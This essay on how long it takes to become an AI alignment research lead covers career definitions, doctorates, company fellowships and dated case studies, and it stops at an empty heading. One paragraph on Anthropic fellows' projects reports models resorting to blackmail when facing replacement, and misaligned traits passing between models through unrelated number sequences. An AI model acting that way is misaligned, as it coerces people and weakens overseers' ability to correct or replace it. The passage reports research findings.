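# How long it takes to become an independent research lead in AI alignment

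## What independence means and when to start counting

AI alignment research is the technical work of getting AI systems to do what people want. Much of it consists of finding out whether a given system is misaligned, meaning that it aims at things people do not want. Alignment is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also covers deliberate misuse and the reliability of models on unfamiliar inputs. Head counts and career guides usually cover all of AI safety.

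Companies, nonprofits, universities and governments all employ people to do alignment research. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which build some of the largest models, have safety teams. Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center are nonprofits dedicated to the work. University groups include Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and the UK government runs an AI Security Institute. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical safety has about 600 full-time equivalents, up from about 300 in 2022. The total is rough because it adds up guesses for each organisation, based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work. Commenters thought it was too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team above 40, where the table has 30, and another argued that the true total might be 50% higher or even double, because earlier estimates had kept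 rising.

The table behind that count lists 69 organisations. Of these, 53 were founded in 2021 or later, and 54 have ten people or fewer. So most places where somebody could direct alignment researchers are at most about five years old, and in a group of four, the founder probably directs the other three.

People who enter the field usually begin by working on someone else's research questions. Some later set the questions and have others working on them. How many years that takes depends a good deal on the definition of independence and the starting year.

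### Contributors and leads

The usual distinction comes from *AI safety technical research*, a career review by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on choosing work. It separates research leads, who propose projects, manage a team and set direction, from research contributors, who concentrate on carrying out the research. In experimental work, contributors have to be very good programmers. Leads program less but need more theory and more research taste, the ability to judge which questions, experiments and directions are worth pursuing. Professors are leads who also teach and supervise graduate students.

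Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022) gives an earlier version of the same split, copied almost word for word from a career FAQ by Rohin Shah, who has since run AGI safety at Google DeepMind. In this version, leads add value mainly by choosing and leading good projects, and contributors mainly by executing projects quickly. Shah conceded that nobody can fully separate the two. A lead who can't execute at all will choose badly, and a contributor makes small choices throughout the day about what to try next.

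Job titles help only a little. DeepMind at that time had Research Scientists and Research Engineers, and expected only the scientists to lead projects, though an engineer could lead one after persuading a manager and some collaborators. Anthropic gave everyone the title "Member of Technical Staff". 80,000 Hours describes the boundary between the two roles at some large laboratories as increasingly blurry. Anyone dating careers from CVs therefore has to consider what the person was doing, not just their title.

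Under a stricter definition, independent researchers choose their own research questions without needing a supervisor's approval. A research lead does this for a line of research and also directs other researchers who work on it. Rogers-Smith's guide uses a looser definition, under which some independent researchers count as leads although they may direct nobody. The DeepMind engineer who talked a manager into a project led it in the everyday sense but was not independent.

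Nobody escapes approval altogether, of course. The head of a team answers to an executive and a grant-holder to a funder. What matters is whether somebody above has to agree to the question itself. If a company limits a team to eight people and leaves its topics alone, the head of that team is independent. A scientist who needs a signature for each new project is not, even if the signature always comes. (It may always come because the scientist has learned what not to ask for, which is one reason why people's own accounts of how free they are deserve some caution.)

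### Three tests that come apart

Three tests apply to any career: whether the person chooses the questions, directs other researchers, and controls money or posts. The third is not part of the definition of a lead, but it affects how long someone stays one. A lead who cannot hire keeps a team only as long as someone else pays for it. Even well-established organisations have limits on hiring. Some of those that MATS, a mentored research programme, interviewed in late 2025 could have supervised more people, but internal headcount rules prevented it.

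Professors with their own laboratories, and founders of small nonprofits, normally pass all three. Plenty of others do not.

An independent researcher living on a grant has no supervisor and so chooses the research questions, but that may be the only test of independence the researcher passes, since the grant covers one salary and there is nobody to direct. Several entries in the table of organisations are of this kind, with one full-time equivalent each, including Stephen Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI. Even the choice of questions is limited, because the funder chooses among proposals. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews that MATS held in early 2024 with people across the field about whom they wanted to hire or fund. The funders of independent researchers who were interviewed saw plenty of talented applicants,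 but wanted more proposals within a few established directions and fewer speculative new agendas. Applicants who know this will write their proposals accordingly, so the funder's preferences partly shape their questions before the grant begins. They are still freer than employees, because the funder judges their plans when they apply and not every week.

The opposite case is a manager who directs researchers on somebody else's agenda and does not choose what they work on. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, commented under the MATS report that managers were the most important role the team was then trying to fill. The team member quoted the advertisement, which sought experience with people and projects and enthusiasm about "our research agenda and mission", so the agenda was already set. Google splits the job in two, according to Ryan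 Kidd, who helps run MATS. He said in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (2026) that research managers look after the science, people managers look after the staff, and the two roles are somewhat distinct. "Manages six researchers" on a Google CV could therefore describe either role.

Grantmakers can pass the money test without passing the others. They don't direct research and may have no research questions of their own, but they influence which agendas exist.

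The right test of independence depends on what you care about. For a researcher who mainly wants to work on what they think matters, choosing their own questions is enough, and a grant can allow that early on. Someone who cares about how much research the field produces will put more weight on directing people. In the comments under the MATS report, yams estimated that one manager makes room for five to ten more hires, and is worth two and a half to five employees if the organisation could not otherwise have hired those people. This estimate is rough and holds only if the organisation can find people to hire, but it implies that a good manager with no research agenda contributes more than many independent grantees. The case for requiring both abilities is that a manager without research questions depends on someone else to supply them, and a line of research with only one person on it ends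 when that person stops.

### Two measures of time

Time to independence has two reasonable starting dates. The count of years since first degree begins when the person receives a bachelor's degree. The count of years since entry begins with their first published or paid work on alignment, whichever came first. Both counts end at the person's first role directing other researchers.

In an invented example, a woman earns a mathematics degree in 2017, spends some years on other things, and publishes her first alignment paper in 2021. In 2022 she wins a grant of her own, and from 2024 she directs three researchers on the questions she has been pursuing.

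| Year | What happens | Years since first degree | Years since entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | First degree | 0 | – |
| 2021 | First alignment paper (entry) | 4 | 0 |
| 2022 | Own grant; chooses her own questions | 5 | 1 |
| 2024 | Directs three researchers | 7 | 3 |

She became independent five years after her degree and one year after entering the field, and a research lead two years later. Her path therefore took one, three, five or seven years, depending on the starting point and the milestone. Anyone who quotes one of these figures without saying what it measures can make the path look short or long.

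If she had instead finished her degree in 2007 and worked as a physicist for fourteen years before the 2021 paper, she would be a lateral entrant, someone who comes to alignment with research experience from another science. Her years since entry would still be three, but her years since first degree would rise to seventeen. Both figures are correct. The longer count is more useful to a student who wants to know how long the whole path takes, because the physicist may have learned to do research in those earlier years. The shorter count is more useful to someone planning a training programme who wants to know how soon this year's intake might supervise others. 80,000 Hours reports having seen exceptionally talented people move into AI safety from other quantitative fields in less than a year, but that is the time they took to enter the field and doesn't show when they began leading research.

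The date of entry can also be unclear. 80,000 Hours points out that much academic work relevant to safety, such as work on how small changes to an input fool a model, isn't labelled as safety research. If the invented mathematician had published a paper of that sort in 2019, one reader would start counting there and get five years since entry, while another would ignore the paper and still get three. Paid work is easier to date, but a stipend from a short training programme counts as pay and may put entry well before anyone would call the person a researcher in the field. Months of unpaid reading beforehand don't count.

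Both measures end when someone starts directing others, because that leaves a record, such as a name on a staff page, a line on a CV or a list of supervised papers. There is usually no record of when someone began choosing their own questions, apart from the start of a grant. However, both measures also end for people who manage someone else's agenda, though they are not independent leads. For those careers, one has to check separately whose questions the team was working on.

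### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

People also reach leadership through different types of work, and the 2024 MATS report has the most widely used names for them. It is based on 31 anonymous interviews, each lasting between half an hour and two hours, with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. The report presents a distilled consensus without saying how many interviewees held each view, so readers cannot check how much agreement lies behind a given sentence. It is also out of date as a guide to hiring. yams and colleagues warned that the order of priorities held only for that moment, and a write-up of later MATS interviews reported that the types had lasted while the emphasis among them was shifting.

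Connectors join theory to experiment and start new lines of research. The report's examples include Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris. The first test they pass is choosing their own questions, and they tend to pass the other two by founding something. According to the interviewees, most small safety organisations formed around the ideas of one connector who wanted a team to pursue them, so they had little use for another. Kidd similarly said in 2026 that hardly anybody hires connectors, because the good ones are already well known and often have organisations. These are the connectors who succeeded. The report also found many aspiring connectors applying to training programmes and few employers interested in them, and one interviewee complained about "idea guys" whose ideas were not very good.

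Iterators are good at running many experiments in quick succession and learning from each. They can be useful to a team almost immediately. Early on, they may work on a problem simply because they have heard that it matters. With experience they become more selective, and some go on to lead teams, though according to the report others may never do so. An iterator therefore tends to pass none of the tests of independence at first, and gradually starts choosing questions and directing people, often within one organisation. Kidd puts most people in the field in this group.

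The examples of iterators include Neel Nanda, who was leading a Google DeepMind team at 26, and Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic. Olah is hard to classify, because two years earlier Rogers-Smith's guide had named him, alongside Christiano, as a model of someone who sets good, novel research agendas, which is very nearly the definition of a connector. The report does say that few people fit one type purely and that the types converge with experience, so the types are more useful for describing beginners than for sorting people who already lead.

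Amplifiers know enough about the research to be useful in it, and are best at communicating and at managing people and projects. They may serve, in the report's words, "as lieutenant to someone with stronger research taste". They meet the test of directing others and sometimes control posts too, but they generally do not choose the research questions, so by the strict definition most never become research leads, however senior they get. Organisations began to need them badly at around twenty staff. Several interviewees who were hiring for these posts thought that people with vision and taste tended to be bad at compromising, and had decided to hire people who could compromise.

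The types should differ on the two measures of time, although yams and colleagues did not record the timing of anyone's career. Iterators had almost always proved themselves in another field first, which adds to their years since first degree. Connectors get better at reasoning about AI safety mostly by doing it in long arguments with others who do the same, so more of their learning should come after entry. Organisations often hired amplifiers with little or no background in AI safety, so an experienced manager from another industry could be directing alignment researchers within a year of entry without ever having picked a research question.

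## The doctorate and the university post

80,000 Hours says "the vast majority" of AI safety research leads have a doctorate, though it gives no count. It treats the degree as practically the default for anyone who wants to lead research, mainly because it gives practice in setting and carrying out one's own research agenda. Universities require the degree for professors.

### From admission to a first post

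Applicants need research experience before they start a doctorate. 80,000 Hours thinks that getting into one of the top twenty machine-learning programmes probably requires being first author of a paper at a workshop (a small meeting attached to a conference) and third author of a paper at a major conference such as NeurIPS. Applicants also need references, ideally from professors they have worked with, but professors get too much email to answer all of it. Some applicants therefore spend a year or two as a research assistant, though these posts are also competitive. An assistant learns to carry out somebody else's project and gains papers and a referee. This time counts towards the years since first degree and, if the project is about alignment, towards the years since entry.

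The doctorate takes four to six years. Students often start on questions their supervisor suggests, and the first couple of years of any research career are spent largely on learning the basics. Students gain feedback and a publication record, though the amount of feedback varies widely. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that the most famous supervisors are often the worst, because they are too busy or are good at research but bad at mentoring, which is a separate skill. The usual advice is to ask a supervisor's current and former students frank questions before accepting a place.

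Later the student settles on a thesis question. The doctorate differs most from a junior job at this stage, because a student can often work on whatever they like. Nanda says that "no one can really stop you" and that supervisors are often fine with this, while managers in industry are less likely to be. A student with a relaxed supervisor may therefore be choosing their own questions two or three years before the degree ends, although nobody works for them yet and they control no money.

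After the doctorate some people take a postdoc, a fixed-term research post that gives them time to publish without a thesis to finish. Postdocs vary a lot in length. Jan Leike (discussed below) had one of six months, while Chandar Lab, a machine-learning group at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, lists a former postdoc who stayed from June 2021 to December 2023 and then became an assistant professor. Others go straight to a faculty post or a company team. That choice affects how soon they can lead, since an assistant professor can take students at once, while a new scientist at a company usually joins a team that someone else runs.

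Getting from a first degree to a faculty post takes four years for someone who goes straight into a four-year doctorate and is hired directly afterwards. It takes ten and a half years for someone who spends two years as an assistant, six on the doctorate and two and a half as a postdoc, and a separate master's degree would add to that.

### Leike, Shah and Krueger

Jan Leike took his first degree at Freiburg and then a master's in computer science, according to Wikipedia, which gives no year for either. His doctorate, at the Australian National University, was on the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. He dates the thesis to 2016 on his homepage. After a short postdoc at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he joined DeepMind. The earliest alignment paper in his list of selected publications dates from 2017 and describes how to train a system on human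 preferences, a method that companies later used on chatbots. In 2018 he was first author of a paper proposing a research direction for alignment.

It isn't clear whether anyone worked under him at DeepMind. He moved to OpenAI in 2021, and by June 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever were co-leading its new Superalignment team. So he was directing others within about six years of entry, and possibly much sooner. He joined Anthropic in May 2024 and was co-leading its Alignment Science team in March 2025.

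Rohin Shah started his doctorate in 2014 on program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs. In his fourth year, he became convinced that building safe AI mattered, so he changed subject and joined the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. According to CHAI's page *Rohin Shah*, his doctorate ended in 2020. His dissertation argued that an AI system could work out some of what people want from the present state of the world alone, because people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. During his doctorate he also wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly publication on recent work in the field.

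Rohin Shah was a research scientist on DeepMind's safety team by January 2021, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation* (2021). Wiblin, introducing an interview with him in June 2026, describes him as head of AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind and a safety researcher since 2017. When he first directed other researchers is unknown. Nanda named him as part of DeepMind's safety leadership in July 2025, so if he directed nobody at the start of 2021, he began doing so between four and eight years after entering the field.

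David Krueger trained in deep learning from 2013 to 2021 under Yoshua Bengio and two other supervisors. Those eight years may include a master's degree. In 2018 he interned on DeepMind's safety team and co-authored Leike's research-direction paper, so he had entered alignment by then. In 2021 he became an assistant professor at Cambridge, where he could take his own students, and in 2023 he was also a research director on the founding team of what is now the UK's AI Security Institute. He moved to Montreal in 2024, where Mila's *David Scott Krueger* lists him as an assistant professor with a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. He is on leave for 2026 and is not taking new students. In 2025 he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that organises the public against the race to build superintelligence, so the work he leads now is mostly advocacy.

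Jacob Steinhardt also went from a doctorate to a professorship, at Berkeley, but we can't calculate how long it took him without verified dates for his degrees and first post.

| | Jan Leike | Rohin Shah | David Krueger |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree | Freiburg, year unknown | Year unknown | Year unknown |
| Doctorate | Thesis 2016 | 2014–2020 | In training 2013–2021 |
| Entry | 2017 or slightly earlier | 2017 | 2018 or earlier |
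| First role directing others | 2023 at the latest | Between 2021 and 2025 | 2021 |
| Latest known post | Co-lead of Alignment Science, Anthropic (March 2025) | Head of AGI Safety and Alignment, Google DeepMind (June 2026) | Assistant professor, Montreal, on leave for 2026 |
| Years since first degree | Unknown | Unknown, at least 7 | Unknown, at least 8 |
| Years since entry | About 6 or fewer | 4 to 8 | 3 or more |

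The minimums for Shah and Krueger assume that each had a first degree before starting graduate work, and the real figures could be higher. No minimum is possible for Leike because the start of his doctorate is also undated.

The two measures differ so much here because most of the training came before entry. Leike had finished his doctorate when his first listed alignment paper appeared, and Shah had spent three years on another subject. These doctorates added years to the time since first degree but very little to the time since entry. All three people had research experience when they entered, so the three to eight years in the bottom row do not show how long a graduate without any would take to lead a team.

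Krueger's case is the most awkward. In *David Krueger*, a short profile on the site of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technology, he writes that he went into AI because he was worried about its effects on society, particularly human extinction. So his deep-learning training was preparation for safety work from the start, even though his first alignment work on record came five years into it. From his point of view, the path took at least eight years. The three-year figure comes from counting only published or paid work.

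### A professor's first students

Both measures end when a professor's first student arrives, but that student still has to be trained. A professor who starts in the autumn has usually missed that year's admissions, so the first doctoral students may arrive a year later. If they take four to six years, they finish five to seven years after the professor was hired, and most will then need more time before they direct other researchers.

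The page for Chandar Lab, which isn't an alignment group, lists one doctoral graduate, who took four years and three months (August 2020 to November 2024). That is near the fast end of the usual range, but lists of former members tend to make a group's students look fast, because slower students who started at the same time are still enrolled and so aren't listed (a problem called right-censoring). Most of the master's students who finished took between one and a half and three years, and four others switched to a doctorate after about a year.

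The doctorate delays the arrival of new research leads, but students can speed up their professor's research well before they graduate. A second-year student can already run experiments on the professor's questions and write papers.

Supervisors also move during that time. A student who started with Krueger at Cambridge in autumn 2021 and took the usual four to six years would have finished between 2025 and 2027, but Krueger left Cambridge in 2024 and went on leave from his next post in 2026. Students can follow a supervisor or change to another one, and some professors stay for decades, but anyone choosing a new professor because of the professor's research agenda has good reason to ask where they expect to be in five years.

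Team leads at companies avoid most of this wait by hiring people whom someone else has trained. Nanda told Wiblin about recruiting Josh Engels, a doctoral student in interpretability whose work he thought was fantastic. Engels left his doctorate several years early to join Nanda's team at Google DeepMind. If company teams hire many people this way, university groups will grow more slowly than their intake suggests, though some of those who leave may reach a leading role sooner.

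### Whether the degree is worth its time

According to 80,000 Hours, someone who could get into one of the top ten machine-learning doctorates is on track to become a research lead. This could be because the doctorate teaches people to lead, or because admissions committees are good at finding people who would have led research anyway. If the second explanation is right, the years spent on the degree may be partly wasted. In the same career review, 80,000 Hours says that being the sort of person who could get a doctorate would help to show fit for research jobs, which slightly supports the second explanation.

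The fact that nearly all leads have doctorates isn't enough to decide between the two. This evidence also has a survivor bias, because it leaves out everyone with a doctorate who never led anything. And today's leads trained when there were few other places to learn, since most safety organisations did not yet exist in 2014, the year Shah started.

Nanda has only an undergraduate degree. When Wiblin asked him on the 80,000 Hours podcast how he had done so much so early, he said it was mostly luck, listed some other causes, and added with a laugh that the most important was "not wasting five years of my life in a PhD". More seriously, he said that he got into interpretability when it was tiny, and that people who join a small, fast-growing field can quickly become some of its most experienced members, largely regardless of how good they are. He also enjoys managing people, which he thinks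 many researchers do only grudgingly.

Leike, Shah and Krueger were also in alignment by 2018, when the field was still small. Arriving early may partly explain why people rose quickly both with and without a doctorate, which weakens both sides of the argument. Somebody starting in 2026 has many more people ahead of them and can't assume that either route will be as fast.

It is also unclear whether skipping the doctorate made Nanda faster once he was in the field. When Wiblin interviewed him, he had worked in interpretability for about four years and was already leading a team. Krueger took three years to go from his first known alignment work to a faculty post. Nanda's advantage is clearer when measured from their first degrees, since Krueger took at least eight years from his to reach that post.

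A doctorate usually delays a researcher by less than its full length. 80,000 Hours argues that beginners at a company also spend their first couple of years learning, and that a student with a good mentor and topic can do work as useful as they would have done elsewhere. If two years of learning are unavoidable, a doctorate of four to six years adds at most two to four years, and less if the thesis is itself good alignment research. The argument fails for students with an absent supervisor or a topic they don't believe in, and it is easy to get tied to such a topic. For them, the delay could be close to the full length of the degree.

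Nanda and 80,000 Hours disagree less about the purpose of a doctorate than they seem to. Nanda thinks doctorates are often better than company jobs for people who want to start new research agendas. Some researchers he respects recommend the degree for that reason, and he describes it as being thrown into the wilderness for a while to work out what to do. 80,000 Hours considers this solitude a drawback because students go for long periods with little supervision or feedback, and many find it isolating. I suspect each description is right for some people.

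Shah's career fits Nanda's account best. He switched from program synthesis to safety after three years, which a manager who had hired him for program synthesis would have had little reason to allow. Leike's career fits it less well, since his thesis was on reinforcement learning theory and he set out his own alignment agenda two years later, at a company.

These three careers can't show that a doctorate raises anyone's chance of becoming a research lead. This section includes these people because they took the degree and succeeded, and nobody has tracked those who started alongside them.

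### What laboratories ask for

Some jobs, especially those leading research, require a doctorate, according to 80,000 Hours. Three laboratories have published hiring tests that don't mention a degree, but these are for more junior roles. DeepMind's safety team said that it would probably want to interview a would-be research engineer who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted people who could write a complex new feature for a major machine-learning library, or fix a serious bug in one, in a few weeks. The Alignment Research Center was open to theorists with no research background, and looked instead at things like creativity and experience of proving theorems. These tests date from around 2023, so they are weak evidence of what the same employers require in late 2026.

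The more recent hiring of Engels partly supports each side. Google DeepMind didn't require him to finish his doctorate, but Nanda was sure of him because of the research he had done as a doctoral student. An applicant with neither a doctorate nor comparable published work would have to convince a team lead some other way.

Nanda therefore thinks people should treat a doctorate as a place to learn and leave when something better comes along, such as a research job at a serious organisation that they expect to go better than the degree. He admits he is biased, having just benefited from someone doing so. The kind of job also matters, because some company teams give researchers a good deal of freedom, while others want an engineer or a researcher who will stay within a fixed agenda. A student who leaves for one of the more restrictive teams may earn more and learn to program better, but get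 less practice at choosing questions than they would have had by staying. Students can often easily take a year's leave of absence first, which lets them try the job without giving up their place.

How soon powerful AI arrives also affects the decision. 80,000 Hours considers it plausible that AI will transform society by the end of the 2030s, but still thinks that fit for a particular doctorate matters more than the delay, partly because students can drop out if the evidence changes. Someone who starts in the autumn of 2027 would finish between 2031 and 2033, and would probably not have students or a team until later. Anyone who expects the important decisions to come before then can justify the doctorate only by the work they would do during it.

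A few people take the steps in the opposite order. Rohan Subramani founded Aether, an independent laboratory that works on the safety of AI agents, after an undergraduate degree at Columbia and several research internships. He then accepted a doctoral place under Zhijing Jin at the University of Toronto and planned to keep running Aether while he studied. If he was already directing researchers at Aether, both of his counts stopped before the doctorate began.

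## Residencies and promotion inside company laboratories

Company laboratories also train research leads, and they pay people while they learn. A recruit may begin in a residency, a fixed-term training post inside the company, or in a fellowship, a mentored programme of a few months that ends without a guaranteed job. Those the company then hires work on someone else's project. After a while, some start to direct a project informally, deciding what two or three colleagues should try next, although those colleagues still report to somebody else. The company may eventually give one of these informal leads a team.

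Many people skip steps, and several current leads were hired directly as leads. The sequence of steps still matters for measuring time, because informal leadership is seldom recorded. Careers at companies can therefore look slower from outside than they were, since someone may have been directing colleagues for some time before a staff page showed it.

### What a laboratory provides and what it wants

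The main attractions of a large laboratory are computing power, its own newest models and experienced colleagues. Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that his colleagues at Google DeepMind are much better placed than outsiders to get a safety technique into Gemini, Google's main model. They can work on the model directly, and they know which evaluations the product teams care about, including some private ones.

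They also learn why a company turns techniques down. In Nanda's experience, decision-makers consider whether a technique solves the problem, how it affects the model's performance, how much it costs to run and how hard it is to build in. A monitor that blocks harmful requests is useless if it often blocks ordinary ones, and he says papers often don't check for this. Changing the code that serves a model is awkward because many other teams use it and have to work out whether the change affects them. A company lead who ignores these constraints, as an academic can, will choose projects that nobody adopts.

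Companies are less open about what gets someone promoted. The best evidence is an undated OpenAI job advertisement, *Technical Lead, Safety Research*, for someone to set research directions, goals and milestones and personally lead exploratory projects. OpenAI wanted candidates with a strong record of practical safety research who had "led large research efforts in the past". It listed four or more years in AI safety and a doctorate "or other degree" as advantages. The advertisement doesn't mention hiring or managing staff, so somebody else might manage the researchers whose work the lead directs.

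Because these posts call for people who have already led something, a contributor who has never directed a project can't easily get one. Contributors usually gain that experience informally, when a manager hands over part of a project. In 2025, for example, Nanda's team had started applying interpretability to Google's products, and Nanda said that Arthur Conmy, whom he had earlier mentored, was actually running that work.

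Companies can also hire people who have already led elsewhere instead of training their own leads. Jan Leike co-led a team at OpenAI before co-leading one at Anthropic. Sam Bowman, who finished his doctorate in 2016, was on leave from a professorship at New York University when his homepage described him as leading an Anthropic research division on technical safety. Ganguli, who started and leads Anthropic's societal impacts team, was previously the founding research director of an AI institute at Stanford. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so it had little time to train its own leads. An older company might rely more on promotion.

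### The Google Brain Residency

Google ran the best-known early residency, though it taught general machine learning, not alignment. Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, took its first 27 residents in 2016 for twelve months each. Metz and Liu (2017), in *The Google Brain Residency Program*, described how residents learned the literature, designed experiments and ran them on Google's computers. By July 2017, the first class had published over 30 papers at leading venues and had 18 more under review. That is a little over one published paper per resident, though some papers had several residents as authors.

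Many residents in the first class stayed at Google Brain as full-time employees, and others began doctorates at universities such as Stanford, Berkeley and Oxford. Metz and Liu gave no numbers for either group. Both were former residents writing on Google's blog, so they had reason to stress the successes. Their account shows that the residency often preceded a doctorate rather than replacing it. One resident, Melody Guan, had planned to take a doctorate in statistics but enrolled in computer science at Stanford instead.

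The residency seems to have offered a good deal of freedom. Guan said she could research topics of her own choosing, and Sam Smith, a resident with a doctorate in theoretical physics, said on Google's page for the programme that he had "complete control over my research". Both accounts come from Google's publicity. Such residents were choosing their own questions within a year of arriving, a part of independence that company jobs are supposed to delay. They were still not leads, since nobody worked for them and they could choose their own questions only while the post lasted.

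Google later renamed the scheme the AI Residency and expanded it. Meckley (2019), in *Highlights from the 3rd Cohort of the Google AI Residency Program*, reported nearly 100 residents in nine locations and announced that future residents could extend their stay to 18 months. These posts appeared within three years of the first class finishing, too early to show which residents would become research leads. At least one resident, Colin Raffel from the first class, later became a professor with his own research group, though it works on machine learning in general.

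### Fellowships at Anthropic and OpenAI

The current programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI are shorter than Google's residency and focus specifically on safety. Anthropic's Fellows Program started in early 2025 and has had more than 200 fellows. They work for four months, with close mentoring from Anthropic's researchers and about $15,000 a month for computing. Fellows get some practice at choosing research questions, but they choose from ideas pitched by mentors and then shape the project with the mentor.

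Fellows' projects can be substantial. In one, fellows put 16 leading models into simulated companies and found that models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals. In another, fellows trained a model on number sequences written by a second model that had a preference for owls. The first model picked up this preference, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Misaligned behaviour passed between models in the same way, provided they shared a base model.

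According to Anthropic, over 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts joined the company full time to work on safety. It says many more went to other organisations but gives no figure. These numbers come from a page inviting applications, and they don't show how the fellows would have done without the programme. Anthropic chose them for their research ability, so some would surely have found safety jobs anyway. We also don't know how many of those hired have since supervised anyone. Anthropic names no former fellow who leads a team, and even the first cohort has had less than two years to reach that position.

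OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship in April as a pilot for outside researchers. The fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, so the first fellows have only just started and it is too early to know what they will do afterwards. OpenAI provides mentors, a monthly stipend, computing support and a workspace in Berkeley, and expects a paper, benchmark or dataset by the end. It did not announce the number of places.

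OpenAI's fellows get credits for using its models but, unlike employees, no access to its internal systems. They can study how a model behaves but not how a safety technique gets into a product, which Nanda considers one of the main things insiders know. A fellow who does well will have a publication and a referee at OpenAI, but will still be new to the company if it hires them.

Lead positions also depend on the company keeping its teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) noted that OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved its superalignment team, which Leike had co-led, and its AGI-readiness team. When a company closes a team, the contributors can usually move to another project, but the lead positions disappear.

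| | Google Brain Residency | Anthropic Fellows Program | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| First intake | 2016 | Early 2025 | September 2026 |
| Length | 12 months, later up to 18 | 4 months | Just under 5 months |
| Participants | 27 in the first class, nearly 100 residents by 2019 | More than 200 so far | Not announced |
| Known destinations | Google, doctorates, universities, nonprofits | Over 35% of past fellows to Anthropic, others to safety work elsewhere | None yet |
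| Former participants known to lead a team | Raffel, outside alignment | None named | Too early |

### Olah, Nanda and Marks

Chris Olah has no degree. He dropped out of university to support an acquaintance whom the police had wrongly accused of making bombs. In 2012 he won a Thiel Fellowship, which gave him $100,000 to work on what he liked for two years. He spent about a year on 3D printers before turning to machine learning, as he explained in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. Michael Nielsen, who was writing a textbook on neural networks, treated him much like a graduate student for six months or a year. Yoshua Bengio accepted him for a doctorate, but Olah didn't take the place.

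Chris Olah went to Google Brain after giving a talk there, for an internship that lasted two years. It was in effect a long residency before Google had a residency programme. He spent most of his time trying to work out what goes on inside neural networks, which very few people were then studying. Wiblin, who interviewed him, put his time at Google Brain at four years, but Olah thought it was five or six. He then wanted to build a group around his own approach to interpretability. His manager and Jeff Dean, who had taken him on, agreed that Google probably wasn't the best place for it, so he moved to OpenAI and founded a team there.

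He became a lead four to six years after his Google internship, if that was his entry into alignment. The gap was four years or less if his entry was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper he co-authored, since he left OpenAI in December 2020 to help start Anthropic. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) still described him as a co-founder in June. He has no degree, so years since first degree can't be calculated, but he had a team of his own within eight years of starting the Thiel Fellowship.

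Nanda finished his undergraduate degree in 2020 and dropped his plan to take a master's. He turned down an offer from Jane Street, a trading firm, and spent a year on three internships at different AI safety organisations, none of which he enjoyed much. Olah then offered him a job at Anthropic, where he was about the fourth person on the interpretability team.

Nanda later joined Google DeepMind expecting to work as an individual researcher. A few months after he arrived, the head of its interpretability team decided to step down, and Nanda took over during the following months. The date of the handover is unknown, but by September 2025 he was 26 and led about eight people. Innovators Under 35's *Neel Nanda* (2025) also describes him as leading the team at 26. He took five years or less to reach the role, counting from either his degree or his first internship. He still led the team in May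 2026, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, which gives his title as Senior Research Scientist.

Both counts might be shorter if mentoring is treated as directing researchers. By the time of the podcast, Nanda had mentored about 50 junior researchers over four years, mostly outside his job, so he may well have been directing other people's work before he had a team.

Sam Marks received his doctorate in mathematics from Harvard in May 2023 for work on p-adic Hodge theory, a part of number theory, according to his homepage at the time. He had entered alignment the summer before as a MATS fellow. After Harvard, he took a postdoc in interpretability under David Bau at Northeastern University. He had probably joined Anthropic by January 2025, when he was posting recommendations for safety research directions that had appeared on the company's alignment blog.

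Samuel Marks now leads the Cognitive Oversight team in Anthropic's Alignment Science group, according to his MATS page. The team aims to judge AI systems by the processes behind their behaviour as well as the behaviour itself, for example by detecting when a model is lying even if its answer gives no sign of it. He can't have taken more than about four years from entry to reach this position.

Evan Hubinger belongs with these three. He has led a team at Anthropic and earlier worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. We don't have verified dates for when he finished his degree, entered the field and first led a team, so we can't calculate how long he took to become a research lead.

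| | Chris Olah | Neel Nanda | Sam Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree | None | About 2020 | Year unknown |
| Doctorate | None | None | 2023, pure mathematics |
| Entry | 2016 or earlier | 2020 or 2021 | Summer 2022 |
| First role directing others | 2020 at the latest, OpenAI | 2025 at the latest, Google DeepMind | Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic |
| Latest known post | Co-founder, Anthropic (June 2026) | Head of interpretability team, Google DeepMind (May 2026) | Head of Cognitive Oversight team, Anthropic (undated) |
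| Years since first degree | Not applicable | 5 or fewer | Unknown, probably at least 4 |
| Years since entry | 4 to 6, or fewer | 5 or fewer | 4 or fewer |

All three changed employers between training and leading research. Olah trained at Google and first led research at OpenAI. Nanda trained at Anthropic and leads research at Google DeepMind. Marks did a fellowship and a postdoc before joining a company.

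Logan Graham's career, in a neighbouring area, can be dated more exactly. The curriculum vitae he supplied for a congressional hearing (Graham, 2025) lists an economics degree in 2015, an Oxford doctorate on machine learning in 2020, and the post of head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team from November 2022. That team evaluates the capabilities of advanced models, so it isn't doing alignment research in the strict sense. Graham became its head seven years after his first degree and about two years after his doctorate. Nanda's path from his first degree was at least two years shorter.

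### What an earlier science saves

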